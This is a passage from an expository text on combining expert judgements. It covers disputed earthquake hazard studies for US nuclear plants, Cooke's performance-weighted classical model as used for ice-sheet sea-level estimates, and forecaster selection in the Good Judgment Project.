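Neither experiment changed how many courses of action people could choose from, so they can't show whether a panel that compares four treatments decides better than one that votes yes or no on a single treatment. Having more options may also bring its own problems. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that people spread money and choices across whatever groups the options came in, though less so if they had relevant experience. Ding and Feldman mention one successful replication of that work and one failed attempt, which used bowls of sweets. They also describe a study in which experienced recruiters picked applicants who varied more on whichever trait the researchers had used to group them. A committee dividing a safety budget among "hardware", "software" and "training" might give each about a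 third, whatever the risks.

Sometimes the list leaves out the best course of action. Adding a catch-all option doesn't solve this. An analyst can assign a probability of, say, 20% to "all other causes" and plan for it, but no agency can carry out "some other action". Better calibration wouldn't help either, because a panel might estimate a device's risks perfectly and still vote to reject it without ever considering approval for a narrower group of patients.

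The list can also affect the choice among the options on it, since dropping a losing option can reverse a Borda count. But a panel that votes on a fixed list cannot choose an option that was left off, such as accelerated approval for aducanumab. The Voyager scientists avoided this problem because engineers could modify a trajectory for them before the final decision. The FDA asks device panel members who voted no whether different restrictions would have changed their answer, which can also uncover a missing option. A member who voted yes but would have preferred a narrower approval has to volunteer that preference.

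## Two earthquake risk studies of US nuclear plants that disagreed

Experts who give numbers instead of choosing from a list may differ by a factor of a thousand, and someone has to combine their answers. In the 1980s, two organisations used experts to estimate how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did the other for the companies that own them. According to *Imperfect science* (Hanks, 1997), the two studies' median estimates generally agreed, but their means differed by a factor of 100 or more at several sites.

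### What the experts had to estimate

Both studies estimated the chance per year that the ground at each plant would shake harder than a given level, such as an acceleration of 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity). Repeating the calculation for many levels gives a hazard curve. The curve covers only the shaking, and the risk of an accident also depends on how well the plant withstands it.

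The calculation requires a map of the zones where earthquakes start, the rate of earthquakes of each size in each zone, the largest magnitude possible there, and a model of how shaking weakens with distance. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that scientists do not know what causes them, and respected experts interpret the same records differently. An earthquake of about magnitude 7 struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and nobody knew whether another might strike somewhere with no history of large earthquakes. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* reports that the NRC commissioned the Livermore study partly because the US Geological Survey had urged it in 1982 to assess that possibility. The NRC also recommended that the industry run an independent study for comparison.

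Livermore covered 69 sites. Eleven experts each drew a map of source zones and estimated the earthquake rates, and five others supplied the ground-motion models. Livermore then combined the results from all 55 pairings of a source-zone expert with a ground-motion expert. It deliberately kept discussion to a minimum to avoid influencing anyone's choice of model.

EPRI covered 56 of the sites and organised its source experts into six teams. For ground motion, its analysts held workshops to gather information, then chose and weighted three models themselves, without a panel.

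### How one estimate can dominate a mean

If four experts put the chance of severe shaking at one in a million a year and a fifth puts it at one in a thousand, the mean of their estimates is (4 × 0.000001 + 0.001)/5, or about 2 in 10,000 a year, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 99.6% of it.

The geometric mean multiplies the five estimates and takes the fifth root, which is the same as averaging their exponents. Four of the exponents are −6 and one is −3, so the average is −5.4 and the geometric mean is about 4 in a million. The median is one in a million. The three measures behave differently when only the fifth expert's answer changes.

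| Fifth expert's estimate (chances in a million a year) | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,001 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 201 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 |

An extremely high estimate takes over the mean, while an extremely low one hardly affects it. The geometric mean treats the two alike, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero whatever the others thought. (For probabilities this small, averaging log odds, a method used with forecasters, gives almost the same result.)

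The mean is still the right figure for a decision if the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. In that case, there is a one in five chance that the true risk is one in a thousand, and the regulator has to plan for it. If an accident would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $20 million a year using the mean and $100,000 using the median. A $10 million upgrade would pay for itself in six months using the mean, but would take a century using the median.

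Adding geometric means can also understate the total hazard when it comes from several sources. Suppose two experts agree that a site's total hazard is 1,010 in a million, but one assigns 1,000 of it to a northern fault and 10 to a southern one, and the other does the reverse. The geometric mean for each fault is 100, so the two add up to only 200, while the arithmetic means add up to the 1,010 that both experts agreed on.

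If the fifth expert's estimate gets a weight of one fifth only because the panel has five members, using the mean lets one person decide the result. When hardly any other specialist shares that expert's view, no one thinks the estimate has a 20% chance of being right. The regulator then bases its decision on a number that four of the experts reject and the fifth considers too low.

### Where the gap came from

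Something like this happened with expert 5, one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts. The Department of Energy's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* divides Livermore's median estimate for shaking of 0.20 g at each site by EPRI's. A ratio of 1 means the two studies agree.

| Sites | Typical ratio with expert 5 | Typical ratio without expert 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 |
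| Sites on rock | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Sites on soil | 1.68 | 1.24 |

At a typical rock site, removing Expert 5's input from the Livermore study closes almost the whole gap between the two studies. Expert 5 had adapted ground-motion data from the western United States to the east, and reviewers questioned the method. These ratios compare medians, which were already close in the two studies. Expert 5 probably had a larger effect on the means, since Livermore had recognised that this input could dominate the upper end of its results.

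Another part of the gap came from how Livermore asked about earthquake rates. Seismologists describe a zone with the formula log N = a − bm, where N is the number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude m. Livermore asked its experts for a and b and for the uncertainty in each. Suppose an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 1, but the expert thinks b could also be 0.9 or 1.1. The best estimates imply an earthquake of at least magnitude 4 every ten years on average, and one of at least magnitude 7 every 10,000. If a stays at 3, changing b to 0.9 or 1.1 changes the average time between earthquakes of at least magnitude 7 to about 2,000 or 50,000 years.

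But those values of b would also mean a magnitude 4 earthquake every four years or every 25 years, and the historical record may rule out both. An expert who is sure that magnitude 4 earthquakes occur every ten years has to change a whenever b changes, and the range of intervals for magnitude 7 then shrinks to between 5,000 and 20,000 years. If the three values of b are equally likely, the mean rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes falls from 2.1 to 1.2 per 10,000 years, while the median stays at 1. Asking about a and b separately can therefore raise the mean hazard even if no one believes that large earthquakes are more common.

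In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, in face-to-face interviews with the historical data in front of them. It asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes and how sure they were. Sobel reports that every expert's uncertainty shrank significantly while their preferred rates changed little. The new earthquake rate estimates and new ground-motion estimates together reduced the mean hazard at 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30. The rate estimates alone reduced it by a factor of about 5, and the ground-motion estimates by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site.

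This is good evidence that procedure mattered, but procedure wasn't the only thing that changed, because the ground-motion experts had also seen newer research at a workshop. It also doesn't show that EPRI had been right. The Department of Energy noted that Livermore's ground-motion models covered a much wider range of opinion than EPRI's, and a study that leaves out dissenting models will also produce a lower mean.

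The choice between mean and median still mattered after the revision. At the Arkansas plant, the revised mean annual chance of shaking above about 0.25 g was 73 in a million, and the median was 17 in a million. For shaking above about 1 g, the mean was ten times the median.

### The committee's procedure

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Some participants wanted it to decide which study was correct. It declined and instead wrote a procedure for future studies, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). The committee had concluded that hazard studies differ mostly because of how people run them, not because of the earth science. It criticised earlier studies for giving experts too little time to argue face to face, deciding on equal weights in advance,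 and leaving nobody clearly responsible for the result.

The procedure aims to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would hold if all of them studied the problem. It does not ask experts to vote for the best model. The committee thought experts could agree on this range even when they disagreed about the science. In one of its trial workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if limited to one, but the weights they gave to the whole set of models were similar.

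The procedure separates jobs that earlier studies had often mixed up.

- **Proponents** argue for a particular model or hypothesis.
- **Evaluators** question the proponents and judge how credible each position is, including their own.
- **Integrators** turn the evaluations into a single probability distribution and take responsibility for it.

Resource experts, such as a geologist who has mapped a nearby fault, supply data. One person can have more than one role, but everyone always has to know which role they are in.

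The amount of work depends on how disputed and important a question is.

| Study level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the literature and weights the models |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate, then evaluates the positions |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators gives its own judgements, and an integrator leads the discussion and combines them |

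A single study can mix levels. Budnitz and colleagues give the example of a large suspension bridge in Illinois, where geologists disagree about traces of prehistoric earthquakes. The study could treat those traces at Level 3 and everything else at Level 1.

At Level 4, after long discussion, each panel member gives a personal estimate with its uncertainty. Each then estimates what the whole community of specialists would conclude if it had the same information. The two estimates can differ without contradiction, since a member may think that most specialists would give a higher figure. The integrator looks for agreement on the community's distribution and otherwise expects to weight the members equally. As a last resort, the integrator can weight them unequally or use looser judgement, drawing the combined curve by hand after studying the members' reasons.

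The committee deals with outliers by distinguishing the panel from the community. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the damage scale, would occur throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that view a fifth of the total weight. But if the panel, perhaps including the outlier, agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would take the view seriously, the integrator can give it a weight of 1/100 without ruling on who is right.

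This helps less than it seems to when estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. In the five-expert example, cutting the fifth expert's weight from 1/5 to 1/100 lowers the mean from 201 to 11 in a million, but that expert's estimate still accounts for 91% of it. The weight would have to fall below about 1/1,000 for the other four estimates to account for most of the mean, and no one can estimate a community's opinion that precisely. Finding out why the expert disagrees is more useful than adjusting the weight for an outlier this extreme.

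### Cost, power and the lack of a test

A Level 4 study is expensive because it needs months of preparation, a team to lead it, several workshops and a panel of leading specialists who can spare the time. A National Research Council panel that reviewed the procedure cited the sponsors' remark that such analyses had to be "cost-effective" to be useful. The committee replied that most questions don't need a panel of specialists, and that an integrator working alone can handle even the hardest ones, though with somewhat less confidence in the result.

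The integrator also has considerable power, including deciding whether an expert is an outlier, whether the panel represents the wider community and, in extreme cases, whether to remove a member. The committee insisted that an integrator is not a "super-expert" with the final say on the science. It required full documentation and recommended agreeing in advance on the grounds for removing an expert. It also wanted outside reviewers to follow complex studies from the start, though it conceded that they would lose some of their independence by doing so. Documentation is probably the best of these safeguards, because a critic who has the individual estimates can combine them differently.

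A deeper objection is that the procedure may represent expert opinion accurately and still be wrong about earthquakes. It gives all panel members the same data and models, because equal weights make sense only if the experts are about equally well informed and depend on one another's sources to a similar degree. This removes misunderstandings but, like any discussion, makes the remaining errors more alike. The committee argued that public policy should rest on the knowledge of the whole scientific community, not on the few experts who happen to be on the panel. That is a reasonable defence of the procedure's fairness, but it doesn't address the objection about accuracy.

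The accuracy of these estimates is very hard to check. Thirty years of records from 69 sites provide 2,070 site-years of data. If the chance of severe shaking at each site is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number of occurrences in that period is 0.2. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected number is 0.02. Either way, the most likely result is none. Performance weighting can check the experts' general judgement but not these estimates.

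The committee had no outcomes to test the results against, so it set the more modest goal that they should remain stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. As with the debris rankings, stable results may still be inaccurate.

### Later guidance and observed shaking

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued practical guidelines in 2012, based on 15 years of studies that had used the procedure. The guidelines kept its framework but changed what the integrator should represent, from the views of the informed community to the range of technically defensible interpretations. The change partly addresses the objection about accuracy, since a popular view now needs evidence behind it. It also gives the integrator more power, because the integrator has to decide what is defensible. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues,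 2018) revised the guidance again.

The organisations behind the rival studies also began to work together. EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC spent four years building a joint model of earthquake sources, which replaced the models in use since the late 1980s, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*. The NRC then asked plants to use it to reassess their earthquake hazard. Using a single model avoids the embarrassment of two official answers, but it also removes the comparison that exposed the problems.

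The estimates have continued to change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had based its reference probability for new plants on the chance that shaking would exceed the design level at 29 existing sites. It put the median at 1 in 100,000 a year. The NRC later noted that preliminary work by the US Geological Survey in 2004 had raised this figure to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models. Using a median had protected the reference probability from outliers, but not from a change in most specialists' views.

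Hazard estimates have been easier to check against real earthquakes in California than in the east. Seismologists have compared the national hazard maps with shaking recorded since 2000, but the central and eastern states had almost no instrumental records, so there they relied on reports of what people felt and what was damaged. Such a short record mainly tests estimates of weak, frequent shaking, which may be right even if estimates of the rare, violent shaking that threatens a reactor are wrong.

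Parts of the calculation are easier to test than the final hazard. Small earthquakes are common enough to show how shaking fades with distance, even where large ones are absent. The USGS's *Ground motion and seismic hazard in the central and eastern United States* (2023) describes work for the NRC that evaluates newer ground-motion models against the available data. A similar check might have shown whether expert 5's model suited the east, though applying results from small earthquakes to large ones would still have required judgement.

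## Weighting experts by test performance in sea-level estimates

Nobody could test the earthquake experts on the hazards they were estimating, but organisers can test experts on other questions from the same field. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for doing this in the 1980s, called the classical model. Each expert answers seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will, and experts who do well get more weight on the question that matters. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used the method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, something computer models of the ice still predict poorly.

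### What the ice-sheet experts judged

The organisers invited 31 scientists, and 22 took part in early 2018, 13 at a workshop in Washington and nine at one near London. The organisers looked for people who had recently published on ice sheets, sought a mix of ages, genders and specialisms, and avoided inviting several people from one research group. They excluded the answers of two participants who had misread a definition or a baseline, leaving 20 experts.

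An ice sheet gains mass from snowfall and loses it when meltwater runs off or glaciers discharge ice into the sea. The experts judged accumulation, runoff and discharge separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They did this for four dates between 2050 and 2300 and for two temperature paths, which level off in 2100 at 2 °C and 5 °C above pre-industrial levels. For each of the resulting 72 quantities, an expert gave a 5% value, a 50% value (the median) and a 95% value, where the percentage is the chance that the truth falls below that value. The truth should therefore fall between the 5% and 95% values 90% of the time.

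The organisers also asked how the quantities depend on one another, such as how likely runoff is to exceed an expert's 95% value for it if discharge from Greenland exceeds its own 95% value. The probability would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but extreme warmth could easily drive both. With 5 °C of warming, the dependence that the experts described raises the panel's 95% value for the total rise by 2300 to 9.7 metres, from 8.2 metres if the three ice sheets are independent.

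There were 16 seed questions. The briefing note's example, taken from an earlier study, asked for the average climatic balance (roughly, snowfall minus melting) of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009–10. The organisers use such questions to see whether experts can give a range that honestly reflects their uncertainty, and don't expect anyone to know the figure.

### From seed answers to weights

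An expert's three values divide the possible answers to a seed question into four bins: below the 5% value, between the 5% and 50% values, between the 50% and 95% values, and above the 95% value. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these bins in the proportions p = 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The actual proportions over N seed questions are s₁ to s₄, and their distance from the expected ones is the relative entropy:

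D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin adds nothing to D, and D is zero when the proportions match exactly. For a well-calibrated expert, 2ND approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose there are ten seed questions and an expert's bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 true answers. Then D = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751, so 2ND is 15.0 and the calibration score is about 0.002. Six of the ten true answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only one should have, which is a typical pattern of overconfidence.

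| True answers in each bin | Inside the 90% range | 2ND | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 0, 5, 4, 1 | 9 of 10 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

The last three rows show how coarse the score is. A 90% range should contain nine of ten answers, yet an expert with eight inside the range scores higher than one with nine. This happens because ten answers can't be split into the ideal 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Differences between good scores therefore mean little, though a gap as large as the one between 0.68 and 0.002 is still very informative.

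Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also measures informativeness. For each question, the analysts take the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. If an expert's bin i has probability pᵢ and covers a share rᵢ of this interval, the expert's informativeness on that question is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). The expert's score is the average over the questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who states 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, while one who states 35, 50 and 65, a range half as wide, scores 0.79.

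An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness if calibration is above a cut-off, and zero otherwise. If the expert with the wide range has a calibration score of 0.68 and the one with the narrow range has 0.002, the products are about 0.15 and 0.0014. The narrow range is more than three times as informative, but the expert who gave it receives less than a hundredth of the other's weight, and none if the cut-off is 0.01.

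The cut-off is meant to encourage honest answers. Over a long series of questions, the p-value of anyone who states ranges they don't believe will fall below the cut-off, so the best strategy is to say what they think. The proof holds only in the long run, however, so it doesn't guarantee this with 16 questions.

Finally, the analysts combine the experts' whole distributions in a linear pool. Averaging the stated values instead is easier but can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that ranges averaged this way failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

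### Who got the weight

Only eight of the 20 ice-sheet experts received any weight, and two of them shared nearly 60% of the total. The scores and weights below come from the supplement to Bamber and colleagues' paper. The number of misses follows from the calibration scores, because only certain bin counts can produce each score.

| Expert | True answers outside the 90% range, of 16 | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
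|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.399 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.517 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.147 | 1.28 | 11% |
| 12 | 5 | 0.090 | 1.68 | 9% |
| 27 | 5 | 0.090 | 1.51 | 8% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.090 | 1.41 | 7% |
| 24 | 6 | 0.036 | 1.96 | 4% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.026 | 1.68 | 3% |
| Twelve others | 7 to 12 | below 0.004 | 1.45 to 2.44 | 0% |

A well-calibrated expert would miss one or two of the 16 test questions. Expert 3 missed one but gave the least informative ranges on the panel, while the expert with the narrowest ranges had a calibration score of about 0.000007. Calibration scores differed between experts by a factor of tens of millions and informativeness scores by a factor of less than three, so the differences in the experts' weights come almost entirely from calibration.

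The organisers set the cut-off at 0.01. The usual procedure tries every possible cut-off and keeps the one whose pool scores best on the seed questions. Here that was 0.399, which would have left only experts 3 and 14. Bamber and colleagues preferred wider representation, which lowered the combined score only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480.

Weighting all 20 experts equally gave a calibration score of 0.128, compared with 0.629 for the eight weighted experts. The equal-weight ranges were, if anything, too wide, since all 16 true answers fell inside them, but 11 of those answers were on the same side of the median.

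The weighting lowered the sea-level estimates substantially. The supplement reports some pooled estimates with dependence between the parts and others without, so the table compares means, because the mean of a sum is the same either way.

| Pool | 2100, +2 °C | 2100, +5 °C | 2200, +5 °C | 2300, +5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 experts, equal weights | 34 cm | 86 cm | 298 cm | 447 cm |
| Best eight, equal weights | 25 cm | 63 cm | 217 cm | 316 cm |
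| Best eight, performance weights | 24 cm | 59 cm | 189 cm | 287 cm |
| Best two, performance weights | 27 cm | 56 cm | 171 cm | 286 cm |

(These figures leave out the rate at which the ice sheets were already losing mass in 2000–2010, which adds about 8 cm per century.)

For 2100 at 5 °C of warming, excluding the twelve low scorers lowers the mean by 23 cm, and weighting the other eight unequally lowers it by only another 4 cm. The test therefore affected the result mainly by excluding experts. An organiser who wanted a simpler procedure could drop the experts who fail and weight the rest equally, with nearly the same result for this century.

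With the existing rate of loss added back, the published median for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 at 5 °C of warming is 51 cm, and the 95% value is 178 cm. At the 95% value, thermal expansion of seawater and melting mountain glaciers would take the total rise past two metres. Even after the weighting, these figures are well above those in the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. That report put the ice sheets' contribution under similar warming at 19 cm, with a likely range of 6 to 35 cm, compared with the experts' likely range of 22 to 112 cm.

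### How well performance weights predict

Nobody can yet check an estimate for 2100, so researchers test the method on the seed questions. They set the weights using some of the seeds and test the resulting pool on the rest, a technique called cross-validation. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights. For each choice, they score the pool on the other two seeds, and then average the results.

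Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, scoring each pool on seed questions that had not been used to set its weights. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 26 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The typical ratio of its score to that of equal weighting was 1.44. When Colson and Cooke scored each pool on the same questions that had set its weights, performance weighting won 32 of the 33 comparisons, with a typical ratio of 3.4. Much of its apparent advantage in that test therefore came from reusing the questions.

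Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, and the typical ratio of the two scores was 1.63. About three quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level, which is a strong reason to test them.

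The advantage of performance weighting comes entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-back seed questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting, where a perfectly calibrated pool would average 0.5. Performance weighting is therefore slightly less well calibrated, but its ranges are much more informative. That suits someone who needs a usable estimate. It is less clearly suitable for an engineer designing a sea wall, for whom a range whose upper end is too low is worse than one that is too wide.

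Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both reviews, which use the method's own score to evaluate it. A more neutral test is how close the pool's median comes to the truth. Cooke and colleagues used the plain average of the experts' medians as a benchmark. Its typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool. (They call the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but it is a 39% reduction.) Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and pooling their distributions. Performance weights reduce the remaining error by only about 12%.

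One question from a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why pooling helps. The experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of 48 experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both pools were close to 200.

### Clemen's objection

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen became the first to ask whether performance weights would do as well on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng later used the same technique and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but not when they looked at 40.

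Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and their pooled forecast is 50%. If one toss that came up tails is removed, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The pooled forecast then rises to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% for heads, leaving only 32% for tails, the result it has to predict. Removing a toss that came up heads does the opposite. Every removal shifts weight towards the expert who is wrong about the missing toss, and over ten tosses the pooled forecast looks about 90 times worse than it is.

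The bias is real and is worst when the experts are about equally good. Holding back a fifth of the seed questions has some of the same bias, because removing the questions an expert got wrong always makes that expert look better. If anything, 42 wins out of 49 understates the advantage of performance weighting. Lin and Cheng's results are harder to interpret, because their figures differ from those of the standard software and nobody has established why. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani ran a larger test, using every possible split of the seed questions in 62 mostly older studies. It favoured performance weighting in 45.

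Performance weights do better on average, but not in every study. In Colson and Cooke's analysis, the ratio ranged from 0.44 for a panel on surgery in San Diego to 7.5 for one on errors by flight crews. It was 0.88 for an earlier ice-sheet panel, so equal weights did slightly better there, even though performance weights had looked two and a half times as good on the seeds used to set them. In a follow-up to the ice-sheet study, performance weighting nearly halved the mean estimate of the rise by 2100 at 3 °C, from 62 cm to 34 cm. Colson and Cooke suggest that organisers could run the cross-validation for their own panel and use equal weights if performance weights fail it. That seems sensible, though with so few seeds the check will be noisy.

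### Few questions, and different ones

With ten seed questions, one or two answers can change an expert's weight drastically. The expert with bin counts of 0, 5, 4 and 1 scored 0.68. If one more true answer had landed above the top of the expert's range, making the counts 0, 4, 4 and 2, the score would have been 0.30. Another such miss, making the counts 0, 4, 3 and 3, would have lowered it to 0.06.

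Defenders reply that the differences between experts are usually far larger than this. In a typical panel, the best calibration score is at least 10,000 times the worst. Colson and Cooke also found no correlation between the number of seed questions and the advantage of performance weighting, although few of their studies had more than 16 seed questions. The reply is convincing for the lowest-ranked experts. A well-calibrated expert has only about a 1% chance of scoring below 0.01, so the ice-sheet study probably excluded nobody unfairly on this count. The reply is less convincing for the highest-ranked experts, since experts 14 and 3 got four times the weight of expert 9 because of a few answers.

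Some critics suspect that even large differences in experts' test scores are luck, because an expert may be tired or get unsuitable questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each of 49 panels 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of real experts' answers. If the differences were luck, a real panel's average calibration would exceed the median of its shuffled versions in about half the panels, but it did so in 42. They estimate that experts' differences are indistinguishable from noise in only about a fifth of panels.

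That result shows that an expert who does well on some seeds tends to do well on others, but it can't show that the skill carries over to the target question. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, call this carryover one of the method's main assumptions. They see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to transfer to another. They recommend seeds on the same subject and in the same format as the target questions, preferably about measurements due to be published soon after the exercise.

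This assumption is harder to defend in the ice-sheet study for two reasons. Seeds must be about things scientists have measured or soon will, whereas the largest target estimates depend on how Antarctic ice behaves in a climate that nobody has observed. The organisers also used the weights to combine the experts' judgements of dependence, which the seeds did not test. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at giving ranges tended to be worse at judging dependence.

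Defenders of performance weighting usually argue that seed questions test whether experts know the limits of their knowledge, which matters for any question. This is plausible for the worst scores, since a glaciologist who misses 12 of 16 answers about ice is unlikely to give realistic ranges for the year 2300. But a calibration score is much weaker evidence of whether someone has the right theory of how ice cliffs collapse. The twelve excluded experts gave higher estimates on average. If some of them were overconfident about details but right about the collapse of West Antarctica, the weighting removed a warning that coastal planners needed.

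### Relying on one or two people

The classical model often puts nearly all the weight on one or two experts. In the version that Colson and Cooke say analysts use most, one expert got all the weight in 12 of the 33 studies. In the 2018 ice-sheet panel, the choice of expert was also unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with three of the 16 seed questions left out, for all 560 possible sets of three, using the best-scoring cut-off each time. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them got all the weight in some runs and none in others.

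Concentrating weight on one expert doesn't seem to harm accuracy. In the 49 studies, the typical ratio on held-back seeds was 2.0 where one expert had all the weight and 1.4 elsewhere. This makes sense if weight concentrates when a panel has one outstanding member. Consistent with this, the best expert's quality was the best predictor of how much performance weighting helped.

The practical risk is that a heavily weighted expert's mistake goes straight into the result, as expert 5's unusual model did in the Livermore earthquake study. This nearly happened with the ice sheets. At the London workshop, the organisers noticed that "discharge" was ambiguous. Part of the ice in West Antarctica sits below sea level, and seawater takes its place when it melts, so not all of the ice raises the sea. Four experts had counted all of it, including one with a large weight. The organisers corrected that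 expert's Antarctic figures using a computer model of the ice sheet. With equal weights, that expert's error would have affected only a twentieth of the pool.

Lowering the cut-off to include eight experts was a reasonable precaution. Bamber and colleagues also removed each expert and each seed question in turn, and the pooled estimate changed much less than the experts differed from one another. Removing expert 3 or expert 14 changed it the most.

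### Reputation as a substitute for testing

Writing good seed questions takes time and thorough knowledge of the field, so organisers might prefer to give more weight to the most respected experts. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this approach by asking experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed on who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who actually did best, so a shared high opinion of an expert is weak evidence that the expert's estimates are good.

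*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 people who made estimates about the Great Barrier Reef, reached a similar result. Age, academic title, nationality and type of employer made no clear difference to accuracy, calibration or informativeness. The 54 who had published at least one technical report or reviewed paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not. Publication may be a useful criterion for inviting experts, which is how the ice-sheet organisers used it, even if prestige does not help in judging whose estimates to trust.

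## Choosing forecasters by track record in forecasting tournaments

The ice-sheet experts were judged on their answers to 16 seed questions. Forecasters in a tournament can answer hundreds of questions over several years, which gives organisers a much firmer basis for deciding whom to ask, at least about events of the same kind.

The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to forecast events such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most questions had an answer within 12 months. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, thousands of people made over a million forecasts. One team, the Good Judgment Project, won all four years.

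### What the Good Judgment Project tested

The project recruited volunteers from around the world and randomly assigned them to different ways of working. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) is an account by some of the people who ran it. One experiment tested an online course that taught volunteers to compare an event with several kinds of past cases, to average the predictions from any models, polls or expert panels they could find, and to watch for overconfidence. Each year, trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. In another experiment, some volunteers worked alone while others shared news and argued online in teams of about 10 to 15. The team members were more accurate every year.

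The third method, called tracking, assigned forecasters by accuracy rather than at random. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in elite teams. Some of them must have been lucky, since 40 of 2,000 equally skilled people would still finish in the top 2%. Doing well again the following year is better evidence of skill, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that the superforecasters did so over several years.

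However, superforecasters achieved their later results while working with other superforecasters, so those results reflect both their own skill and their teammates' help. This makes no difference to an agency that hires a whole team, but a single superforecaster placed on an ordinary panel may forecast less accurately than they did in the tournament.

The project's researchers found that more than half of the improvement from training, teams and tracking came from less noise, meaning scatter unrelated to the evidence. For example, a forecaster who says 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, with no news in between, is noisy. The researchers had expected training to reduce biases such as overconfidence, and elite teams to find more relevant information.

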